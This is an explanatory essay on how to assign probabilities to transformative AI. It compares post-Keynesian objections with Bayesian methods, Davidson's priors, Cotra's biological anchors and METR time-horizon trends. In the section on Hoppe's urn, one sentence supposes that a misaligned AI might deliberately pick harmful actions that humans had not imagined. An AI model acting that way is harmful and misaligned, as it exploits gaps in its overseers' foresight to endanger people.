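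Their precedent is a US government programme for terrorism insurance, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, spreading radioactive caesium about ten kilometres downwind. This is specific enough for insurers to compare with the policies they have sold. The programme is good evidence that underwriters can price an event they have only imagined. But it doesn't provide evidence that they can estimate how often the event will occur, because it doesn't ask them for the probability of an attack.

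The estimate itself is simple. For each kind of catastrophe the agency multiplies the expected number of events per year, λ, by the average loss, ξ, and then adds up the results. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who relies on observed events and notices an imagined risk only with probability π. On average that analyst's total is too low, relative to theirs, by:

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

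Suppose underwriters expect an event to happen once a century and cause a loss of $200 billion, an average of $2 billion a year. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of noticing the event will, on average, include $0.5 billion of that yearly loss and miss the other $1.5 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues call this shortfall a bias, but they measure it against their own estimate, not the true cost. If the event really happens once in a thousand years, its true cost is $0.2 billion a year, and the analyst who mostly ignored it is closer to that figure than the underwriters are. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss figures but assume that these errors average out to zero. They do consider anxious underwriters who exaggerate a disaster, and find that the analyst who doesn't speculate can then avoid a false alarm.

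Neither estimate includes events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues leave them out of the comparison because no human or machine can detect them, though they warn that someone who has written many scenarios may underestimate what remains. The omission becomes a problem when they work out how long an agency should keep writing scenarios, because the answer depends heavily on what the next unimagined catastrophe is likely to add. They assume that expectations about this are stable and admit that the assumption could easily fail.

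### A probability for "something else"

Bayesians usually complete a partial list of outcomes by adding a "catch-all hypothesis" that covers everything else. A forecaster might give 90 percent to the outcomes she can describe and 10 percent to "something else", so that her probabilities add up to 100 percent. This answers the complaint that probabilities make no sense without a full list. It also meets Carpenter and colleagues' requirement that people can articulate the events, because people can articulate "none of the above".

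Being unable to list the possible outcomes makes it harder to learn from evidence. Suppose an economist gives 50 percent to AI spreading slowly, as electricity did, 30 percent to rapid automation and 20 percent to something else. Productivity then falls for two years while the use of AI soars. She would have given this a 10 percent chance if AI were spreading slowly and a 2 percent chance under rapid automation. To update, she also needs its chance under "something else", but she has no specified mechanism from which to estimate it. Her credence in slow spread rises to 66 percent if she picks 10 percent, but drops to 21 percent if she picks 90 percent because the result looks like something no ordinary account would produce.

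Whatever she picks, the odds of slow spread against rapid automation rise from 5:3 to 25:3. She can therefore compare the outcomes on her list without knowing how likely an unlisted outcome is, but she can't give any listed outcome a firm probability.

The catch-all is also hard to use in decisions. An underwriter can estimate the loss from the Atlanta bomb but not from "some other catastrophe", and a government can't design a specific precaution against an unspecified catastrophe. General preparations, such as emergency reserves, may still help. The economist Tyler Cowen's radical agnosticism about where AI will lead is one reaction to this problem, while some Bayesians look for a rule that sets the probability of the catch-all.

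### Hoppe's urn

The simplest such rule comes from an urn that the mathematician Fred Hoppe described in 1984. It begins with a single black ball of weight θ, a positive number. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, with chances proportional to weight. Whenever the black ball comes out, it goes back together with a ball of a brand-new colour and weight 1. Whenever a coloured ball comes out, it goes back with another of the same colour. After *n* draws the urn holds *n* coloured balls and the black one, so:

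- The chance that the next draw produces a colour never seen before is θ/(θ + *n*).
- The chance of a colour that has come up *k* times is *k*/(θ + *n*).

Nobody has to list the colours in advance. The first draw always gives a new colour, since θ/θ = 1. If θ is 2, the chance that the next draw gives another new colour is 20 percent after 8 draws and 2 percent after 98, and it never reaches zero. The average number of colours is about 4 after 10 draws, 8 after 100 and 13 after 1,000. Small chances add up, so after 98 draws there is a 75 percent chance of at least one new colour in the next 100.

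To use this for AI, a forecaster has to accept several assumptions about how novelty arrives. The order of events must not matter, so a burst of surprises last year means no more than one decades ago. For a given θ, only the number of draws matters, so a hundred draws of the same colour leave the same chance of novelty as a hundred draws of forty colours. (A forecaster who is unsure of θ can relax this, because many colours suggest a high θ.) A new colour must not make further new colours more likely. She also has to decide what counts as a draw and when to start counting. If θ is still 2 and she counts each year since 1956, when AI research got its name, as a draw, the chance of something new next year is about 3 percent. If she starts with ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it is 33 percent.

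A critic would reject most of this for AI, and could cite limits that Carpenter and colleagues admit in their own model. The model also assumes that catastrophes occur independently, but they expect real ones to cluster, with several attacks following the discovery of one weakness. They add that a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might choose harmful actions precisely because humans had not imagined them. In Hoppe's urn, by contrast, every uneventful draw makes a surprise less likely. Carpenter and colleagues want analysts to avoid this kind of reassurance. Nassim Taleb calls it the Lucretius problem, the belief that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

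A Bayesian can answer by changing the urn. Suppose the black ball still starts with a weight of 2 but gains 1 at every draw, as if each advance in AI made further novelty easier. The chance of a new colour after 98 draws is then about 50 percent, compared with 2 percent in Hoppe's urn. By that point an observer could tell the urns apart, because Hoppe's would have produced about 8 colours and the other more than 50. After three draws the chance of a new colour is 40 percent in Hoppe's urn and 63 percent in the other, and an observer can't tell from three results which urn produced them. Forecasters of transformative AI have a record much closer to three draws than to 98, so the probability they give their catch-all depends mainly on which urn they think AI resembles.

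Kay would probably dismiss both urns as small worlds. Sam Savage, Leonard Savage's son, agrees in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), his reply to Kay and King, that it is naive to model large worlds in the same way as small ones. But he compares small models to paper aeroplanes, which teach people about the forces on an airliner, whereas a plastic-brick model may look more like an airliner but can't fly. An urn can be similarly useful to an AI forecaster. If she gives "something else" 5 percent, the urn will show her whether she is assuming that surprises become rarer as AI advances.

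## The Bayesian case for probabilities of one-off events

Bayesians agree with the post-Keynesians that nobody has a frequency for transformative AI, but they deny that anyone needs one to assign it a probability. The people who did most to explain why were the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti around 1930, and Leonard Savage in the 1950s. All three defined probability as the strength of a particular person's belief. A person can believe to some degree that a one-off event will happen, so this definition doesn't require repeated trials.

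### Measuring belief

Keynes had identified probability with logical relations. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Ramsey wrote that he did not perceive any such relations. He suspected that other people didn't either, since they agree so little about which relation holds in a given case. If people could perceive them, two careful people with the same evidence should arrive at the same probability. Keynes could reply that some relations are hard to see or have no numerical value. According to Kay, Keynes accepted Ramsey's argument for a while and then went back to his earlier view.

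Ramsey proposed measuring belief by what people do. Suppose a traveller at a crossroads thinks the left-hand road is correct, and sees someone across the fields who could tell her for certain. She would pay $20 to avoid the detour to ask, and $100 to avoid taking the wrong road. If she is only just willing to make the detour, she must think there is a 20 percent chance that she is wrong, because 0.2 × $100 = $20. Her credence in the left-hand road is therefore 80 percent, even if she never passes that crossroads again.

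De Finetti went further in a 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability does not exist (Part III)* reprints with comments. He wrote that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and ranked objective probability with phlogiston, fairies and witches. He held that only the extent of a person's knowledge and ignorance matters, whether the uncertain thing is a future event, a past event or a digit of π that anybody could calculate. Someone who hasn't looked up the 2,500th digit can have a 10 percent credence that it is a 7, even though the digit isn't random.

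One post-Keynesian argument, made by Shackle and Paul Davidson, is that the odds of some future events don't exist yet. In de Finetti's view, no odds exist outside people's minds, not even those of a dice throw. If he was right, the lack of objective odds is no reason to treat transformative AI differently from dice.

Kay thinks it is meaningless to say that Philadelphia has a 0.7 probability of being the capital of Pennsylvania, because it either is or it isn't. (The capital is Harrisburg.) But a person who doesn't know would surely rather win a prize if the answer is Philadelphia than if a coin lands heads ten times running, which suggests that they consider Philadelphia the more probable of the two.

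Savage's theory infers probabilities from preferences, so someone who would rather have a prize depend on one event than on another thinks the first event more probable. To measure a forecaster's credence that transformative AI will arrive by 2040, we can let her choose between a prize if it does and the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, and vary the number of red balls until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at 30 red balls, her credence is 30 percent. The method assumes that the prize is worth the same to her whether or not transformative AI arrives, and Savage himself identified this assumption as a weakness in his discussion of small worlds.

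### The Dutch book

These methods give each belief a number, but they don't show that a person's numbers should be consistent with one another. Ramsey and de Finetti each argued that they should be.

Dana thinks there is a 60 percent chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2035. Asked for the chance that it won't, she also says 60 percent. A bookmaker sells two tickets, one that pays $100 if it arrives by 2035 and one that pays $100 if it doesn't. By Dana's credences each ticket is worth $60, so she buys both for $120. Exactly one of them pays, so she loses $20 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. If her credences were 40 and 30 percent, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from her for $70 and collect $100.

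The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states that if someone's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices is certain to lose them money. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that prices which obey the rules never allow a sure loss, at least for a finite set of bets. De Finetti called credences of this kind coherent. Each bet pays out only once, so the argument applies to transformative AI as well as to a horse race.

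Checking forecasts for coherence can reveal real mistakes. Someone who accepted both pooled forecasts from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if high-level machine intelligence arrives by 2047, but less for the same ticket on full automation of labour, though the two milestones are nearly the same. A bookmaker could sell her the expensive ticket, buy the cheap one from her and almost certainly keep the difference.

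### Declining to bet

Kay would refuse the bookmaker's bet. He says that rational people don't bet on most things, because whoever offers a bet probably knows more than they do. He illustrates this with a Damon Runyon story in which an old man warns a young one about strangers who offer to bet that the jack of spades will jump out of a sealed pack of cards and squirt cider in his ear. If he accepts, the old man says, it will happen. The warning applies fairly well to AI forecasting, since a trader in a prediction market on AGI may be betting against someone who has used a laboratory's unreleased models.

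Kay, in *The other multiplier effect, or Keynes's view of probability*, admits that he used to teach the Dutch book argument, telling students that people had to act on consistent probabilities because otherwise others would devise schemes to take their money. He now thinks that people don't act on consistent probabilities and that others do take their money, citing the structured products that RBS acquired when it bought ABN Amro. This is a good reply to economists who assume that everyone is already coherent, but a poor one to anyone who says that people ought to be, since the people in Kay's example lost money through their incoherence.

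The refusal to bet is harder to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dana can avoid the loss by not buying the tickets, and that she would make a sure profit if the bookmaker took the other side. A more cautious person could quote a lower price for buying a ticket than for selling it, which avoids a sure loss without settling on a single number. So the trouble with incoherence can't be that it always costs money. Ramsey and de Finetti regarded it as a kind of inconsistency, as when Dana values a pair of tickets at $120 though she can see that they are worth $100.

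Bayesians add that people who refuse to bet with a bookmaker still have to make choices whose results are uncertain. Ramsey observed that anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. Suppose a retraining programme costs $1 billion now and will save $10 billion if transformative AI arrives by 2035, but nothing otherwise. Its expected savings exceed its cost if the chance of arrival by then is above 10 percent. A minister who says "I don't know" and doesn't fund the programme makes the same choice as someone who puts the chance below 10 percent.

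That doesn't establish a specific probability, though. The minister's choice is compatible with 9 percent, with one in a million, and with never having thought about the odds. Only a long series of choices could narrow this down, and Kay denies that people's choices are consistent enough. The argument from forced choices therefore doesn't prove that the minister has a credence.

The Bayesian case gives governments a reason to make their choices consistent. Suppose one ministry spends $60 million on a programme worth $100 million only if transformative AI arrives by 2035, while another spends $60 million on a programme worth $100 million only if it doesn't. Each ministry's choice is sensible if it assigns its own outcome a probability above 60 percent. But whether or not transformative AI arrives by then, the government as a whole has spent $120 million for a benefit of $100 million, even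 though nobody better informed has cheated it.

### Coherent credences that nothing supports

Dana can repair her credences by changing them to 60 and 40 percent, but changing them to 99 and 1, or to 0.1 and 99.9, would also protect her from a Dutch book. The Dutch book argument therefore works against people who say that a number for a unique event is meaningless, but not against Paul Davidson, who says that past data don't justify any particular number.

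An incoherent credence is sometimes better supported than a coherent one. Someone who hasn't computed the 2,500th digit of π can sensibly assign a credence of 10 percent to each possible value. But the correct value is a necessary truth, and strict versions of the coherence rules require certainty about every necessary truth. A bookmaker who had computed the digit could always profit by betting against someone with these credences.

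Ramsey knew that coherence wasn't enough, and he suggested judging the habits by which people form their beliefs. If someone habitually expects yellow toadstools to be poisonous, he wrote, the best degree of confidence is the proportion that really are. By the same standard, a credence in a unique event is well grounded if it comes from a well-calibrated method. Calibration depends on how often the method's forecasts come true, so checking it doesn't require a count of AI transitions. But a good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to AGI.

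### A number for something that has never happened

Bayesians still need a way to choose an initial probability. An early method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that at first every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* sunrises in a row, the probability of another is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

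A forecaster can do the same with years in which nobody has built AGI. Counting from 1956, there have been 70 failures by the end of 2026. Adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success makes the chance of AGI in the next year 1/72, or 1.4 percent. The chance of ten more failures in a row is:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12 percent.

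Laplace's rule looks much worse when applied to 1956, when it would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) objects that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and that a forecaster who begins too optimistic will still be too optimistic after decades of failure. (He is not the post-Keynesian Paul Davidson.) Counting months instead of years in 1956 would have raised the ten-year probability to 99 percent. Today the length of a trial hardly matters, since 840 failed months give 12.5 percent for the next ten years.

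Tom Davidson's remedy is to replace the 50 percent with a lower "first-trial probability", which he writes as 1/*N*. With the other settings he prefers, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is:

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson's central value for *N* is 300, which reduces the chance of AGI in the next ten years from 12 percent to 10/379, or 2.6 percent.

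He gets this value from four reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to AGI to supply a base rate:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 advances with a median completion time of 75 years, and suggests a first-trial probability between 1/3000 and 1/50.
- Technologies that such fields are trying to build now. If ten transformative ones are under way and fewer than one arrives every two decades, the figure should be below 1/100.
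- Developments that transformed work and society. Assuming that there have been two, the figure should be below 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians have resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

Tom Davidson has the best data on mathematical conjectures but considers them the least relevant reference class. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more. Paul Davidson would object to using reference classes at all, because they help only if whatever governed past inventions also governs transformative AI.

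A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, thinks that a "first trial" for AGI makes no sense and that the method is useless. Tom Davidson accepts that AI research isn't really a series of independent trials. He uses the trials to describe how much effort AGI might take, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 amounts to a 25 percent chance of success in the first century of research. People can judge that chance without believing in trials. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models give a much lower yearly chance of AGI at first, but after a few decades it comes within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler model, because they don't specify how many steps are left.

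### Years, researchers and computing power

Forecasters also have to decide what counts as a trial. Counting calendar years treats 1960 like 2025, when far more people worked on AI. Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, made from the vantage point of 2020, rise when he counts effort instead:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
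|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% rise in the computing power of the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The middle row depends on how fast the field grows. Davidson treated 4.3 percent a year, the average growth of American research effort since 1930, as normal for a research field. He estimated from the number of published papers that AI research was growing at about 11 percent. A faster-growing field has more trials each year, so the central estimate rises from 4 to 8 percent.

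Computing power grew faster still. Its price fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson expected another hundredfold fall by 2036. He combined this with two guesses for the cost of the largest training run by 2036, a conservative $100 million and an aggressive $100 billion. With his central settings, these gave probabilities of about 7 and 13 percent respectively. Most of the remaining rise to 15 percent came from putting half the weight on a recent starting date. The conservative guess was far too low, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

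Davidson's best guess of 8 percent is a weighted mixture. He gave 30 percent of the initial weight to each kind of trial and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then adjusted the weights for the failures so far. He set the initial weights by intuition and calls many of his inputs highly subjective.

His conclusion that the failures so far are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon depends less on them. If the yearly chance starts at 1/300, 70 years of failure lower it only to 1/370. Anyone who puts the chance by 2036 well below 5 percent must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Karnofsky similarly argues that thousands of years of failed attempts would be a good reason for pessimism, but a few decades are not.

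The method deliberately ignores how close AI systems have come to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. Now the omission makes the figures too low, because the calendar-year version counts the years since 2020 only as six more failures, although AI systems improved enormously during them.

Suppose a Bayesian starts with a credence of 8 percent that AGI will arrive by 2036, and thinks the progress since 2020 is five times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. Updating on that progress raises her odds from 8:92 to 40:92, and her credence to 30 percent. If she thinks the progress is only twice as likely, her credence rises to 15 percent. She can't determine the right factor from data alone, so she needs judgement for the update as well as for the prior.

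### A difference of degree

For a Bayesian, an insurer's probability of a house fire and a forecaster's probability of AGI are both degrees of belief. The insurer has data on so many past fires that its competitors reach similar figures and one more fire barely changes its estimate. The forecaster has little evidence, so other people disagree with her and one surprising result may change her estimate a lot. On this view, Knight's risk and uncertainty are two ends of a single scale. The economist Milton Friedman, whom Kay quotes, thought Knight's distinction was not valid.

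Davidson's model represents a forecaster's place on this scale with a parameter he calls the number of virtual successes. Two forecasters might both start by giving AGI a 1 in 100 chance each year, one very sure of that figure and using 10 virtual successes, the other very unsure and using 0.1. After a hundred years without AGI, the first would put the chance at 1 in 110 and the second at 1 in 1,100. This partly answers Keynes's point about the weight of evidence, because a Bayesian's full set of beliefs determines how far new evidence will move her.

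Kay is unconvinced by numerical probabilities when uncertainty is high. He complains that people run simulations with one guess after another and treat the spread of results as a probability distribution. He is right that repeating a guess adds no information, but a careful Bayesian presents the spread only as a description of her own uncertainty.

Knight's distinction also still has some practical use, because an insurer can average its losses over many houses, while someone with a well-founded 30 percent credence in transformative AI by 2040 gets only one outcome.

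### Talking to people who accept Knightian uncertainty

Even people who use probabilities may mean different things by them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes two customs in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). People who follow "inside view norms" report what their own model of the world implies. People who follow "Knightian norms" first allow for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify. Someone following Knightian norms who can't imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still report a 10 or 30 percent chance of cooperation.

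Ngo thinks the allowance is reasonable because people often ask the wrong question. Two hundred years ago, someone wondering which science would be advancing fastest in 2023 could have listed every science she knew and every new one she could imagine, and would still have missed computer science.

Ngo imagines a conversation in which the two customs conflict. One person says there is a 90 percent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The other replies that nobody can forecast something so unprecedented with that much confidence. Both become frustrated and never discuss the reasons for the forecast. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk.

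Ngo suggests that the first person instead say she has thought about it a lot and sees very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. The listener can then ask about those few ways, regardless of whether he would translate her statement into 10 percent or 90. Ngo also recommends wording that would still be accurate with a larger or smaller allowance for Knightian uncertainty, such as "we're probably all going to die" in place of "we're all going to die". Speakers who do give a number should explain how they treated that uncertainty.

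Allowing for model error can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose someone's model implies a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, but she thinks the model has only a 50 percent chance of being right. If she would give catastrophe 5 percent without the model, her overall probability is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 5, or 47.5 percent. If she would give it 50 percent, the result is 70 percent. A commenter on Ngo's post made the general point that doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only if the beliefs one falls back on are reassuring. People disagree about those beliefs too, since there are rival base rates for extinction.

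Ngo estimates what he calls Knightian uncertainty from the sort of evidence behind a model, such as how long someone has thought about the subject and how many of her predictions have come true. Knight said people can't measure the uncertainty he described, so Ngo belongs with the Bayesians who see the difference between risk and uncertainty as one of degree. His advice is still useful to people who disagree with them, because a post-Keynesian who rejects every percentage can discuss whether there are few plausible ways to survive.

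Ngo also argues that this uncertainty often makes little difference to what people should do, since the best strategy is usually the one that their actual models support. That is plausible for a researcher choosing between two safety projects, but much less plausible for a government deciding whether to halt AI development, because its decision may depend on whether the probability is 10 or 90 percent. Another commenter doubted that better wording would do much to persuade critics such as Tyler Cowen, who disagree about how societies should act under uncertainty.

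### Two coherent forecasters

Eli and Fay both use the calendar-year version of Davidson's model, start in 1956, and count 70 years without AGI. Eli follows Laplace and sets the first-trial probability at 1/2. Fay thinks AGI is extraordinarily difficult and sets it at 1/8000. Eli's probability of AGI within ten years is 10/81, or 12 percent, and Fay's is 10/8079, or 0.12 percent. Their probabilities differ a hundredfold, but no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against either of them.

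Davidson would call both of them unreasonable, since he thinks a first-trial probability above 1/50 or below 1/3000 is hard to justify. But his reasons come from the reference classes, and someone can reject those reasons and still be coherent. Even within his range, the ten-year chance varies from 0.3 to 7.8 percent, a factor of about 24.

Eli and Fay would take a very long time to reach the agreement that Bayesians often expect from people who share enough evidence. After another 70 years without AGI, Eli's ten-year chance would be 6.6 percent and Fay's would still be more than fifty times smaller, at 0.12 percent. Evidence about what AI systems can do might bring them to agree much sooner, provided they agree on how much more likely that evidence is if AGI is near. In the meantime, a minister with a programme worth funding only if the chance is above 10 percent would go ahead on Eli's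 advice and cancel it on Fay's.

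## The case for forecasting from compute and capability trends

Eli and Fay need better evidence than another year without AGI, and some exists. People measure the computing power and money that go into AI and the difficulty of the tasks AI systems complete, and all three have grown enormously since 2020. Forecasters can use these measurements to split the question of when transformative AI will arrive into smaller ones: how fast the inputs are growing, how much ability they produce, and how much ability is enough. They have good data on the growth of the inputs and fair data on the ability those inputs produce, but almost none on how much ability is enough.

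### Compute, capital and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues estimate that it has grown by a factor of roughly four to six a year for the leading models since 2010. Spending has grown too. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and similar companies planned to invest more than $300 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, whereas Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade.

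Investment is an ambiguous sign that AGI is near. The companies that spend the most also make the boldest predictions, and a company may spend heavily only because it fears that a rival will build AGI first. But the motive hardly matters for forecasting compute, because the same money buys the same chips.

Scaling laws connect compute to performance. Researchers have found that a model's loss, the error rate that training reduces, falls as a power of the compute *C*:

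loss = *k* ÷ *C*ᵃ

If *a* is 0.05, each doubling of compute cuts the loss by about 3.4 percent. This pattern has held over several orders of magnitude. But a language model's loss mostly reflects how well it predicts text, and nobody knows what loss corresponds to general intelligence.

Sarma and colleagues name compute, capital and scaling laws as the inputs with real predictive value. Their reasons suggest trusting compute and capital most, because people can count chips and dollars. Scaling laws deserve somewhat less trust because they describe regular trends in loss rather than in the abilities that matter. Specific dates deserve the least, since rewording the question can move experts' estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same.

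### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's brain-based model of 2020, the most influential attempt to get from compute to a date, has four steps.

1. She estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Neuroscientists can count neurons and synapses, but how much computation each one performs is a judgement, and estimates vary by orders of magnitude.
2. She chose what the training run would have to match. A person has lived about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, so one lifetime of learning comes to 10²⁴ operations. Repeating the whole of evolution would take about 10⁴¹. She gave 5 percent to the lifetime anchor, 10 percent to evolution, 75 percent to four anchors in between, and 10 percent to none of them being right. All these weights were judgements.
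3. She projected the price of compute and the largest budget. The price had a long record, from which she expected it to halve about every two and a half years. The budget was more of a guess: $1 billion for the largest training run by 2025, doubling every two years after that.
4. She allowed for better algorithms, which reduce the compute that a given ability requires. She assumed that they would halve the requirement every two to three years.

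The median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, and Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models with updated trends now give central estimates around 2030.

Later reviewers attributed most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She had a single study to work from, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, with a halving about every two and a half years. Later measurements on language models put the halving time closer to eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the compute requirement 16-fold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 33,000-fold.

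Some critics suspect that social pressure also pulled Cotra's answer towards a respectable date, without any intent to deceive. They think that if she had assumed faster algorithms, she might have adjusted another parameter to compensate. Her defenders reply that she had only one study, and that even accepting its result unadjusted would have given too late a date. But her 2022 revision changed about five things, most of which she attributed to further thought and conversation rather than to events. She could therefore have reached an earlier date in 2020 with the same data.

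The episode still counts partly in favour of modelling. Because Cotra had written down a number for algorithmic progress, other people could measure that progress and find the mistake. They could not have done this if she had only said that transformative AI would probably arrive around 2050. Holden Karnofsky also defended the model as a way to bound the date, not pinpoint it. Several training runs have since used more than 10²⁴ operations without producing transformative AI, which supports the low weight she gave to the lifetime anchor.

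### How METR measures a time horizon

Cotra had no measure of how close existing systems were to doing useful work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed one, called the time horizon.

METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time the task takes a human. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Almost all of this is measurement, but METR uses judgement to choose the tasks and to estimate human times where it lacks reliable ones.

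METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI systems with a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, working on a clearly specified task that a computer can mark. METR found that systems do worse on messier tasks. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system can do a day of anybody's job.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the human times matter by reanalysing the data to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is tolerable for forecasting, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the recent pace.

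A more serious problem arose when the systems became too capable for the tasks to measure well. In early 2026, METR described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated (METR 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

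In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the series with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that systems such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

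### Whether the trend is steady

METR's series partly fails Keynes's test of splitting a record into periods, because growth has been exponential in each period but faster in the later ones. The doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but for systems since 2023 it is about 129 days, or a little over four months, with a 95 percent interval from 104 to 158 days, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports.

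Some of that acceleration may come from the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. According to Metavert, the best systems moved from about 4 minutes to between 15 and 30 minutes during 2024, which is within that easier range.

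But growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours in late 2025, and going from there to a 40-hour working week in about a year is three doublings. Fithian found that difficulty does rise steadily over this part of the scale. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a broader objection, that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A straight line on one scale is a curve on another, and the two give different dates when extended. METR's reply, in effect, was to compare how well different curves fit its data. On data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date). METR also rejected the logistic curve, which levels off, because growth had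 shown no sign of slowing. These findings are a good reason to expect the next few doublings, but much weaker evidence for the next ten.

### From a horizon to a date

Given a current horizon and a doubling time, a forecaster needs only a target:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The current horizon is about 40 hours. One possible target is a working month, or 167 hours, since Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink long timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks. Another is three working years, or 6,000 hours, which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project once thought necessary for fully automated coding. The first target is 2.1 doublings away and the second is 7.2. The table starts from November 2026 and uses both the latest doubling time and the slower one from 2019 to 2025.

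| Doubling time | Target of one working month | Target of three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7 months (July 2027) | 26 months (January 2029) |
| 7 months | 14 months (early 2028) | 51 months (early 2031) |

Switching to the longer target multiplies the wait by three and a half, while switching to the slower doubling time nearly doubles it. The target would matter even more if the comparison used only the doubling times that fit recent data, since 104 days and 158 days differ by a factor of just 1.5. Most of the spread therefore comes from the target, which nobody has measured.

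The table is also a little generous, because Kokotajlo's three years referred to tasks that a system completes 80 percent of the time. METR usually uses a 50 percent standard, and the current horizon at 80 percent is shorter.

The formula doesn't account for the type of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the recent acceleration was mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones.

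Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between METR's chart and real work using the laboratories' internal figures. At 80 percent success, the horizons implied by the chart were 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. If horizons on real work lagged the chart but doubled at the same 3.6-month pace, a factor of 33 would be five doublings, or a delay of about a year and a half. That would make little difference to a forecast of AGI in the 2030s. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart implies, and if that continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

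### The AI Futures Project's model

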